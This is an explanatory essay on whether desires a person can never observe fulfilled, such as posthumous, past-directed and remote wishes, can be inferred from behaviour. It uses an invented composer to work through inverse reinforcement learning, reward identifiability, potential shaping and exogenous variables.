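# Posthumous, past-directed and unobservable-outcome desires and the limits of inferring preferences from behaviour

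## The desires in question and what it means to infer a desire from choices

People want many things they will never experience. One person wants to be well regarded after death, another wants a place she will never see again to survive, and a third wants a parent to have forgiven her long ago but cannot find out whether it happened. Philosophers call these posthumous, remote and past-directed desires, and discuss them mostly in the theory of well-being, where they disagree about whether getting what you want benefits you if you never learn that you got it.

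Economists and computer scientists try to infer what a person wants from what the person does. In economics and psychology this is called revealed preference, and the corresponding problem in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The main difference, according to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), is that work on eliciting preferences typically deals with one-step decisions, while IRL deals with sequences of them. An observer can ask what somebody wants without first deciding whether fulfilling the desire would benefit that person, and mathematics can answer a good part of the question of what they want.

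The example here is an invented composer, Mara, who wants her music to be played after her death. She also wants her father to have forgiven her for a quarrel before his death some years ago. And she wants a village that she once passed through, and will never hear of again, to survive. Mara is the chooser, and the observer is any human or machine that tries to infer her desires from her behaviour.

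### Desire, fulfilment and satisfaction

"Desire" has two senses, and picking the wrong one would settle by definition how far desires can be inferred from behaviour. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, separates them with an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling. A man longs to go for a walk in the country, receives a note from a depressed acquaintance, and goes with a sinking heart to sit with him instead. In the behavioural sense, he wanted the visit more than the walk, because wanting something in this sense means being disposed to try to get it, and how strongly he wants it depends on what he would choose it over. In the other sense, he did not want the visit at all, because it held no attraction for him.

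Mara's wish about her father makes little sense on the behavioural reading, because there is nothing she could try to do about it. Attraction fits all three of her desires, since she wants something when she finds it attractive for it to be so, or to have been so, whatever she can do about it. Not everyone accepts that attraction is enough for desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes a simple theory on which dispositions to act are the only essential feature of a desire. A defender of that theory may doubt that a wish that cannot affect action is a desire at all.

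A desire is fulfilled when the desired thing is the case, whether or not the person ever knows it. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg follows W. D. Ross in distinguishing fulfilment from the feeling of satisfaction. Each can occur without the other. Some people reach a goal after years of work and feel only tired or blank, while others feel deeply content because someone has falsely told them that they got what they wanted. Feinberg also credits Derek Parfit with the point that fulfilment sometimes cannot produce satisfaction, because the person will never be in a position to know about it. This is true of all three of Mara's desires.

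Many philosophers write "desire satisfaction" where they mean fulfilment, which can confuse anyone who reads further. Choo (2025) does this in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, noting that satisfaction in this sense requires neither feeling nor knowledge. One of Choo's cases is close to Mara's wish about her father. Helen takes up singing seriously at fifty, looks at old photographs of herself at karaoke, and wants to have sung well on those nights. She does not know whether she did, though that was settled decades before she had the desire.

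Distance in space, like distance in time, can prevent a person from learning whether their desire was fulfilled. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, quotes Parfit's much-discussed case of a stranger with an apparently fatal disease. Parfit wants the stranger to be cured, but never meets him again and never learns that he was cured. Mara's third desire is the same kind of case, with a village in place of the stranger.

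### Two kinds of trace

A desire can show in a person's behaviour even if its fulfilment never affects her. When Mara signs a will that leaves her scores to an orchestra, she does so because of her desire and her beliefs about what executors and orchestras do. She already has both when she signs, and any later performance of the scores plays no part in explaining why she signed.

| Example | Does fulfilment reach the person? | Does the desire affect a choice? |
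|---|---|---|
| Hunger: Mara wants dinner | Yes, she eats it | Yes, she cooks |
| Will-writing: she wants her music played after her death | No, she is dead by then | Yes, she signs the will |
| Secret donation: she wants the village to survive | No, no news ever comes back | Yes, she sends the money |
| Wish about the past: she wants her father to have forgiven her | No, she cannot find out | No, nothing she does can make it so |
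| Watching a match: she wants her team to win | Yes, she sees the score | No, nothing she does can change the score |

The two answers agree for hunger, the kind of case most theories of choice are designed for. The will and the donation are the important rows because the answers disagree there: the person can influence the outcome but won't learn what it is. The answers disagree in the opposite way for the match, since a fan learns the result within the hour but her hope has no influence on it.

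The last column depends on Mara's circumstances as much as on her desires. If a fund for the village exists, she can act on her wish for its survival by donating. If there is no fund, her wish is just as strong but doesn't affect what she does. The row about her father is also simplified, since she might choose to search his letters for evidence.

A "yes" in that column also does not mean that an observer could name the desire. A person who cared only about the act of giving might send the same sum just as secretly. We need a more exact account of how desires produce choices to say when an observer can tell that person from someone who cares about the village.

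### From desires to choices

The standard account uses a Markov decision process, which consists of an environment, a reward function and a discount factor. The environment consists of states (the ways things can be), the actions available in each state, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to the next. The reward function assigns a number to each state, action or transition according to how much the chooser values it, and the discount factor gives rewards less weight the further off they are. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

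*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines a reward function as one that assigns a number to each combination of a state, an action and the state that follows. Although the word "reward" suggests a pleasant experience, the definition doesn't require the chooser to notice these states or be alive in them. An observer who wants to model Mara's hopes for her music can therefore assign a number to a year after her death in which somebody plays her quartet.

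The first calculation leaves those hopes out. Mara has one state, in which she is alive and able to compose, and two actions each year, work and rest. A year of work is worth 3 to her and a year of rest 2. Her discount factor is 0.9, so a reward counts for 0.9 as much if it comes a year later, 0.81 as much if it comes two years later, and so on. If she works every year, her total is 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30, and if she rests every year, it is 20.

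A policy is the rule that gives her action, or the odds of each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total she can expect from there on. To compare actions one needs a finer quantity, the action value $Q(s,a)$: what she can expect if she takes action $a$ in state $s$ now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. In symbols,

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

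where $R$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability of arriving in state $s'$. For Mara, working this year has the value 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30. Resting this year and going back to work afterwards has the value 2 + 0.9 × 30 = 29.

A perfectly optimal chooser takes the action with the highest value every time, so this Mara never rests. Real people are less regular, and a chooser who never varies is also awkward for the observer, who learns only that work beats rest and not by how much. The usual remedy is the softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

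$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\sigma\big)}.$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. With $\sigma = 1$, Mara's one-point advantage for work leads her to work in about 73 per cent of years. With $\sigma = 0.5$ she works in 88 per cent, and as $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero she approaches the perfectly optimal chooser.

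Researchers disagree about what the noise represents. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the economic and machine-learning work on this problem in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find several interpretations of the same formula. Economists usually assume that the chooser makes no mistakes and responds to temporary circumstances that the observer cannot see. On this view, Mara has a good reason to rest in some years. One branch of IRL treats the deviations as errors. Another assumes that the chooser has a taste for randomness itself, though Rawat and Rust say they do not see why anyone should have one. The interpretations can also require slightly different action values, depending on whether the chooser takes her own future noise into account. This makes no difference in Mara's one-state example, because she faces the same future whichever action she takes.

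Now suppose the environment changes so that each year of work carries a one-in-ten risk of ruining her hand, after which she can only rest. Her rewards are still 3 for working and 2 for resting. Working is now worth about 25.3 and resting about 24.7, so the gap shrinks from 1 to roughly 0.53. With $\sigma = 1$ and action values calculated on the assumption that she chooses well later, she works in about 63 per cent of the years in which her hand is sound.

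### From choices back to desires

Planning starts with an environment and a reward function and finds a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with the environment and the policy and looks for a reward function that would have produced that policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem in this form for a chooser who behaves optimally. For a softmax chooser, the first step, recovering differences in value, is simple. The logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference in their values divided by $\sigma$, so an observer who sees Mara work 73 per cent of the time and knows that $\sigma$ is 1 can infer that the value of work exceeds the value of rest by about 1.

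An observer wants the reward function as well as the policy because a copied policy would still predict 73 per cent after the danger to Mara's hand appeared, whereas the observer could calculate the new figure from the rewards. Rawat and Rust give a real case from Denmark, where economists estimated what car buyers wanted under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then computed what the same buyers would do under tax rates the country had hardly tried.

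The inference from choices back to desires can fail for two different reasons. The first is a shortage of data. If the observer has watched Mara for ten years, the estimated gap is 0.85 if she worked in seven of them and 1.39 if she worked in eight. Ten years of observations are too few to distinguish these estimates, but a thousand could be enough, since the typical error in the observed share of working years would fall from about 14 percentage points to 1.4.

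The other reason is that different reward functions can generate exactly the same data. Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function $f$ that turns a reward function $R$ into what the observer sees, such as a policy. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of data from that source can favour one reward function over the other. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data when unlimited data of that kind would determine it, up to differences that the observer has declared harmless. They treat how much can be learned from a small data set as a separate question and leave it to later work.

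An added constant is the standard example of a harmless difference between reward functions. If work were worth 13 to Mara and rest 12, she would behave exactly as she does with 3 and 2, so predicting her behaviour doesn't require knowing which values are right. But suppose her reward function adds 5 to every year in a world where her father forgave her. Work and rest are then worth 8 and 7 if he did, and 3 and 2 if he did not. The gap is 1 in both cases, so she works in 73 per cent of years whether or not he forgave her. Even after watching her for a thousand years, an observer would have no more reason to think she has this desire than to think she is completely indifferent to what her father thought. In this environment, her desire for his forgiveness amounts to an added constant, which the usual definition of identifiability allows an observer to ignore.

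## Which reward functions explain the same behaviour

Two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent when they produce the same policy in every environment the observer has watched. Some differences between equivalent functions are harmless. The simplest is an added constant, as when rewards of 3 and 2 become 13 and 12. Other equivalent functions imply conflicting desires, and they predict different behaviour once the chooser's circumstances change.

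### Constant rewards and changes of scale

If every outcome is worth the same to Mara, no action is better than any other, so every policy is optimal, including the one she follows. A constant reward function therefore fits anything an optimal chooser might do. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes Ng and Russell's solution to this problem, which is to choose, from all the rewards that fit, the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. This gives the observer an answer, but there is no particular reason why a person's real desires should be the ones that make her other options look worst.

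*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) finds that constant rewards remain among the candidates even when the people observed do not act optimally, and a solver may return one of them depending on how it breaks ties. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why a better algorithm cannot avoid this problem. An indifferent person may do anything, including behave exactly like someone with strong desires, so an algorithm that always recognised the indifferent person would have to call the other one indifferent too.

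Noise in Mara's choices helps an observer rule out indifference. Under the softmax rule, she would work in half of all years if she were indifferent, but the observer sees her work in 73 per cent.

Multiplying all the rewards by ten also leaves a perfectly optimal chooser's behaviour unchanged, but it changes a softmax chooser's. If work were worth 30 and rest 20, with $\sigma = 1$, Mara would rest about once in 22,000 years. If $\sigma$ were also 10, she would again work in 73 per cent of years. Choices reveal only the ratio of reward to noise, so a strong desire in an erratic person can lead to the same choices as a weak desire in a steady one. This doesn't affect predictions about Mara alone, but it means that choices can't show whether she cares about her music more than somebody else cares about his.

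### Potential shaping

The remaining ambiguities are easier to see if Mara's choices change her location. Suppose she begins each year either at Home or in her Studio. She ends the year in the Studio if she works and at Home if she rests. Work is still worth 3 and rest 2, wherever she starts.

Potential shaping begins with a function $\Phi$, the potential, which assigns a number to each state. The observer then changes the reward for every move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$:

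$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Let the potential be 10 at the Studio and 0 at Home, with Mara's usual discount factor of 0.9.

| Move | Added reward | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to Studio (work) | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = +9 | 3 | 12 |
| Stay in Studio (work) | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Studio to Home (rest) | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 2 | −8 |
| Stay at Home (rest) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

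The total of the additions over a lifetime depends only on where she starts, even though the new numbers seem to describe a woman who is thrilled to arrive at the Studio and miserable to leave it. If she starts at Home, the total is 0. Moving to the Studio and staying there for ever gives 9 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = 9 − 9 = 0, and moving there and going straight back Home for good gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If she starts in the Studio, the total is −10. Staying for ever gives −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10, leaving at once gives −10, and leaving after a year gives −1 − 0.9 × 10 = −10.

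The general reason is that each year's $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels the following year's $-\Phi(s)$. Over the first $T$ years the additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

and the first term on the right shrinks to nothing as $T$ grows. Every infinite path from Home gains 0 and every infinite path from the Studio gains −10. Mara cannot choose where she starts, so the additions never give her a reason to prefer one path to another. At Home, work and rest have the values 30 and 29, as before. In the Studio they now have the values 20 and 19. The gap is 1 in both places and she still works in 73 per cent of years.

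Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves optimal behaviour in every environment, provided it uses the agent's own discount factor. If Mara's discount factor were 0.5 and the observer kept the additions in the table, moving to the Studio and staying there would gain 9 − 1 = 8 instead of 0, and she would behave differently.

### Rewards for what follows the choice, and for what never happens

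Suppose Mara can post a score to an orchestra, which performs half of the scores it receives. A performance might be worth 6 to her and a refusal nothing. She might care only about having sent the score, which is worth 3 to her either way. Or she might hope for rejection, so that a refusal is worth 10 and a performance −4. The average is 3 in all three cases, so she posts scores equally often. Skalse and colleagues call a change from one of these reward functions to another $S'$-redistribution, where $S'$ is the state that follows the action, because it moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the expected reward fixed.

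If a new conductor raises the chance of a performance to nine in ten, posting a score is worth 5.4 to the composer who wants performances, still 3 to the one who wants to send scores, and −2.6 to the one who wants refusals. Skalse and colleagues prove that the old data give no reason to prefer any of these figures. Whatever expected rewards we choose for the actions whose odds have changed, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and yields those rewards in the new environment.

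The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. An observer could rule out such rewards and count the performance a year later, when Mara is already in the state "the quartet has been performed". In the old environment, the ambiguity would remain as another case of shaping.

An observer can infer even less about the rewards for events that never happen. If no fund for the village exists, the reward for donating to it can be a thousand or minus a thousand, and Mara's behaviour will be the same. Skalse and colleagues distinguish impossible transitions from those that are possible but can't be reached from the chooser's starting state. Mara's whole policy includes what she would do in unreachable states, which an observer can't learn just by watching her life.

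Together, these results show that two reward functions produce the same softmax policy exactly when they differ only by redistribution and shaping. An observer who sees only the resulting life also cannot determine the rewards for unreachable transitions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this kind of result from finite to infinite sets of states and actions, where the policy still leaves open shaping and changes to the reward on events of probability zero. A perfectly optimal policy is compatible with many more reward functions, because any change that keeps the best actions best will fit.

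### Any set of values fits

Cao and colleagues describe the equivalent rewards with a formula. Suppose an observer knows the environment, the discount factor, the noise $\sigma$ and a policy $\pi$ that gives every action some chance. Let the observer pick any function $v$ whatever as the value of each state. Then exactly one reward function makes $\pi$ the chooser's policy and $v$ her values:

$$R(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+v(s).$$

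The observed policy enters only through the first term. The rest depends on $v$, about which the observations contain no information.

With $\sigma = 1$, the logarithms of Mara's probabilities are −0.31 for work and −1.31 for rest. If the observer sets $v$ to 0 everywhere, the rewards equal those logarithms. If $v$ is 33.13 in both places, the formula gives rewards of 3 for work and 2 for rest. (This value is higher than the earlier 30 because this version of the model includes what Mara gains from varying her choices.) Lowering the Studio's value by 10, to 23.13, gives rewards of 12, 2, 2 and −8, as in the shaping table.

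Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $n$ free, one for each state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) confirms the converse, that every reward function that induces the same softmax policy has this form.

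The solution with $v = 0$ describes a chooser who values each act for its own sake and places no value on the state it leads to. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted chooser of this sort. Such a reward fits the behaviour of any softmax chooser, including one who spends her life preparing for something a century away. No record of choices in a single environment can therefore separate the value of an act from the value of what it leads to, and many of the desires discussed here differ from their imitations in just that respect.

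### The economists' convention

Economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences from sequences of choices, which they call dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only part of the reward function that choice probabilities don't determine. Economists usually respond by choosing one action in each state, called the anchor, and assuming they know its reward. In John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the cost of replacement comes from the model's specification, not from the data.

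With the anchor's reward set to 0, the rest follows in three steps. Take rest as Mara's anchor. The log-odds show that work is worth 1 more than rest in total value. Next, the frequency of rest fixes the value of each state, through the equation

$$V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,\text{rest})\,V(s')-\sigma\log\pi(\text{rest}\mid s).$$

For Mara, the equation is $V = 0.9V + 1.31$, so $V$ is about 13.1. Finally, the observer subtracts the discounted future value from the total value of each action, which gives a reward of 1 for a year of work and 0 for a year of rest. Both are 2 less than her real rewards, so the difference between them is still correct despite the convention.

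Setting the reward for rest to 0 in both places causes errors when the states themselves differ in worth. Suppose Mara loves the Studio, and a year that begins there is worth 5 more to her whatever she does in it. Working now gains her 1 this year and, by putting her in the Studio next year, another 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Work is therefore worth 5.5 more to her than rest, and she works in 99.6 per cent of years. An observer who sets rest to 0 in both places will calculate that work is worth 5.5 in both, mistaking her love of the Studio for a love of work. If the Studio burns down and she can only work at Home, the observer will still predict that she works in 99.6 per cent of years, but she will work in only 73 per cent.

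The convention therefore fixes how good a state is, apart from the actions available in it. Many desires are about the state itself, as when people want the world to be a certain way regardless of what they are doing in it.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang's description holds as long as the environment stays the same, since the anchored rewards fit the observed behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust are concerned with predictions for a changed environment, where a wrong anchor gives wrong answers, as it does after the fire. Since economists mostly want the rewards for such predictions, their warning seems more useful.

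*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) loosens the convention by letting the observer fix the average reward over the actions in each state, with any chosen weights, instead of the reward for one action. This average can come from data rather than convention, such as medical records of how patients fared under standard care, but only where somebody has measured the outcome. The paper also proves that an observer who only wants to compare policies within the original environment needs no convention, because all the equivalent rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies.

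### What a second environment adds

If equivalent rewards predict different behaviour when circumstances change, then behaviour after a change is also evidence about which reward is correct. Suppose a flood closes the road from Home to the Studio in half of all years. If Mara works in one of those years, she works at the kitchen table and ends the year at Home. The work is still worth 3 to her, so the real Mara works in 73 per cent of years, as before.

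Another observer settles on 12, 2, 2 and −8 but records them as rewards for working or resting in each place. Mara then gets 12 for choosing to work at Home even in a year when she never reaches the Studio, and she can collect it again the year after. Her best plan is to keep going back Home so that she can set out again. Using the same calculation as before, with $\sigma = 1$ and the assumption that she chooses well later, the observer predicts that she will leave the Studio in about 92 per cent of the years she begins there. She actually leaves in 27 per cent, so a few years of flooding would be enough to show that the prediction is wrong.

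The observer mistakenly attached the extra 9 to the choice of work. If the observer had attached it to arriving at the Studio, Mara would have received it only in years when the road was open. The additions would then have cancelled again, and the flood would have revealed nothing. So the theorems that follow assume that rewards depend on the state and the action, not on the next state.

Cao and colleagues show that two environments, or two discount factors, can fix the reward function up to an added constant, provided that they differ in the right way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the proviso into a test that anyone with a computer can run. Each observed policy leaves one unknown value per state, so two policies leave $2|S|$ unknowns, where $|S|$ is the number of states. Both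 policies must come from the same reward, which gives one equation for every combination of state and action. The harmless added constant always leaves one unknown. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the equations remove all the others:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

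Here $P^i_a$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under action $a$ in environment $i$, $\gamma_i$ is that environment's discount factor, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The rank is the number of independent equations.

Mara has two states, so the rank needs to be 3. The years before the flood and the years during it together give a rank of 3, so the observer can recover all four of her rewards up to a constant. If the second period had no flood, the rank would be only 2, however long that period lasted.

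Within one environment, observing choices made at two different discount factors can also identify the reward function up to a constant. This requires the actions to differ enough in where they lead. If one subtracts the transition table of every other action from that of the first and stacks the results, the rank must be $|S|-1$. Mara's case meets this condition too. But the desires must be the same at both discount factors, and it is hard to see where an observer would find such choices. A second composer with different patience could provide them if she wanted exactly the same things as Mara, but checking that from their choices would require solving the original inference problem for both of them.

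Cao and colleagues note that even when the rank is right, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred rewards if the environments are nearly alike. Rolland and colleagues add that the rank itself is sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, which an observer usually has to estimate. They also prove that no number of environments is enough when part of the state is exogenous, meaning that the chooser's actions don't affect it.

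*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds that contain the same features in different layouts. Demonstrations in one layout recover a reward that works in both, while demonstrations in the other leave several candidates, some of which fail in the first layout. The choice of environment can therefore matter more than the length of observation. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) proves a rank condition for games between two players with opposed interests. An observer who infers the reward from how the players respond to each other can identify it uniquely only if their equilibrium behaviour supplies as many independent equations as there are unknown parameters.

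Rawat and Rust point to recent work in econometrics showing that some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every reward function that explains the same behaviour. An observer can therefore sometimes make these predictions without knowing which reward function is right.

### When the chooser's reasoning is also unknown

All of this assumes the observer knows the rule that leads from rewards to behaviour, whether perfect optimisation or softmax with a known $\sigma$. People deviate systematically from both. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be inferred when that rule is also unknown. They call this rule the planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The observer has to infer both the planner and the reward function from the policy, and many pairs fit it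 equally well.

Take a Mara who works every year without exception.

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best long-run plan | Work 3, rest 2 | She prefers work and acts on it |
| Works, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and works from habit |
| Picks the best action for this year alone | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
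| Picks the worst action for this year alone | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid exactly what she does |
| Picks the worst long-run plan | Work −3, rest −2 | She prefers rest and always defeats herself |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in their no-free-lunch theorem that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy is enough. Observing the chooser in more environments does not narrow down the reward function, because such a planner can also return whatever the chooser does there.

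Preferring simple hypotheses, which is how scientists reject contrived ones, does not rule out the lower rows of the table, even though nobody seriously believes them. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward together as the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Applying the planner to the reward generates the policy, so any pair that fits must contain enough information to do this, and no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The pair that combines "works, whatever the reward" with a reward of zero is hardly more than the policy written down, so it comes close to this minimum. The two pairs that depend only on the current year also come close.

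The last row raises a separate problem. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner minimise it takes only a few extra symbols. The true account of a person and the reversed account are therefore about equally simple, and a helper who acted on the reversed one would work directly against her.

These proofs assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest. They also conjecture that a realistic account of a human is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because of the detail it would need. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a realistic planner would have to get both effects right. The conjecture is plausible, but the mirror-image problem does not depend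 on it.

Changing the measure of simplicity to count a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the degenerate pairs. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, does not exclude them either, because each pair has one very simple component. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the standard examples, but someone could build new ones by using one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest.

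The obvious reply is that people infer each other's desires all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone cannot supply them. Someone who sees Mara sign a will and concludes that she wants her music played has assumed that she signs documents for their effects. Without that assumption, the signature is also consistent with Mara signing whatever her lawyer gives her.

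Later researchers have mostly supplied such assumptions instead of disputing the theorem. One approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* doesn't require the people observed to behave optimally, but it chooses among the remaining rewards using a baseline policy that the observer knows, or assumes, to be much worse than theirs. Economists sometimes fix the reward instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assigns a reward of 1 to winning the game and 0 to losing it, and infers from their serves what the players believe about their chances. That is reasonable for tennis because the observer has little doubt about what the players want.

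*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also covers both *partial identifiability* and wrong assumptions about the chooser. It considers whether a reward is good enough for a given use, not only whether it is the true one. This standard matters because a good fit to behaviour is weak evidence for a planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits the softmax model under some reward, even if the person reasons in a completely different way.

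Data from several environments provide a better test. In Cao and colleagues' result for two environments, there may be no single reward that fits both policies. The flood example has four equations, only three of them independent, so Mara's choices could contradict the assumption that she follows the softmax rule with unchanging desires. An observer can therefore refute a particular planner if the desires stayed the same. But the no-free-lunch theorem implies that the observer cannot find the right planner by elimination, because no test can refute the planner that ignores all desires.

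## Outcomes the chooser cannot influence

Watching a person in a second environment does not help an observer choose between reward functions that differ only about something the person cannot influence in either environment. Mara's wish for the village to survive is an example while no fund for the village exists, because its survival then depends on rain, roads and governments, not on whether she works or rests.

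Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, define such exogenous variables by splitting each state into two parts, $x$ and $e$. The part $x$ is exogenous if the probabilities of the next state factor like this:

$$p(e',x'\mid e,x,a)=p(x'\mid x)\;p(e'\mid e,x,a).$$

The action $a$ appears only in the second factor. What happens to $x$ can still affect $e$. For example, a drought that threatens the village might also raise the price of Mara's bread. But neither her actions nor her circumstances change the village's chances.

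Dietterich and his colleagues wanted to speed up machine learning, not to infer what people want. A program that manages a mobile phone network receives a lower reward when more users are short of bandwidth, but that number depends largely on how many people happen to be making calls, which the program cannot control. The program can learn faster if engineers treat this part of the reward as noise and subtract it. In Mara's case, they would be subtracting her desire for the village to survive.

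### Why the desire does not affect her choices

Suppose the reward is a sum, $R = g(x) + r(e,x,a)$, where $g$ depends only on the exogenous variable $x$. For Mara, $x$ is the state of the village, either "standing" or "gone", and the change to "gone" is permanent. She values each year of the village's survival at $w$, so $g$ is $w$ while it stands and 0 afterwards. As before, $r$ is 3 for work and 2 for rest.

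The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so her expected total under a policy $\pi$ splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t g(x_t)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(e_t,x_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The first expectation on the right has no subscript $\pi$ because it does not depend on the policy. Each year, the probabilities for the village's next state depend only on its current state, so each possible history of the village has the same probability whatever Mara does. The first term is therefore a single number, $G(x_0)$, fixed by the village's initial state, and it adds the same amount to the value of every policy.

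If the village survives each year with probability 0.95 and Mara's discount factor is 0.9, each further year of survival counts for 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 as much as the year before. The sum is

$$G = w + 0.855\,w + 0.855^2\,w + \dots = \frac{w}{0.145} \approx 6.90\,w.$$

If $w$ is 0, always working scores 30 and always resting scores 20. If $w$ is 10, they score 99 and 89. The gap is 10 in both cases.

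Dietterich and colleagues prove the result for the best policy by working backwards from the last year. With one year left, the most Mara can get is $g(x)$ plus the best available $r$, so the value splits as required. Suppose it also splits with $h-1$ years left. With $h$ years left, the value of an action is this year's $g(x)$ and $r$, plus the expected future value of the village and of everything else. This year's $g(x)$ and the expected future value of the village are the same for every action, so they don't affect which action is best. The value therefore splits with $h$ years left too, and any policy that is best for $r$ alone is also best for the full reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023) states the theorem in the same form, with the same condition that the reward is the sum of its two parts.

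A softmax chooser behaves the same way, because $G(x)$ adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state, and the odds depend only on the differences between those values. With $\sigma = 1$, Mara works in 73 per cent of years whether $w$ is 0, 10 or minus 10.

The proof does not depend on Mara's ignorance. If she read a report from the village every morning, her wish for it to survive would still add the same amount to the value of every policy. An observer cannot detect the desire because Mara has no influence over the outcome, as with the fan watching a match.

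### Why more environments do not help

The value of the village is a case of potential shaping. Since $G(x)$ equals this year's $g(x)$ plus the discounted $G$ expected next year, we can write

$$g(x) = G(x) - \gamma\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x)\,G(x'),$$

which is the addition that shaping with the potential $-G$ makes on average. The flood exposed a false reward because the additions no longer cancelled, but it would not expose a false value for the village, because each new environment has its own potential that gives exactly the same $g$. If a civil war cut the village's yearly chance of survival to 0.8, its total worth to Mara would fall from $6.90w$ to $3.57w$, but it would still be the same for every policy.

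Rolland and colleagues prove more generally that if the state includes an exogenous variable, the reward function cannot be identified, even up to a constant, from any number of observed choosers. This holds even if the variable affects the rest of the state and its probabilities differ between environments. For a variable with two values, the proof reduces to a pair of equations in each environment, whose unknowns are the long-run worth of each value. These equations have exactly one solution whenever the discount factor is below 1. An observer can therefore add one constant to all rewards in states where the village stands and another to those where it is gone, and still fit every observed policy equally well.

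The rank test from the flood example gives the same answer. Adding the village doubles the number of Mara's states to four, so the test requires a rank of 7 instead of 3. The actual rank is 6, even if the village's chances also change between the two periods. The missing equation is the one that would determine $w$.

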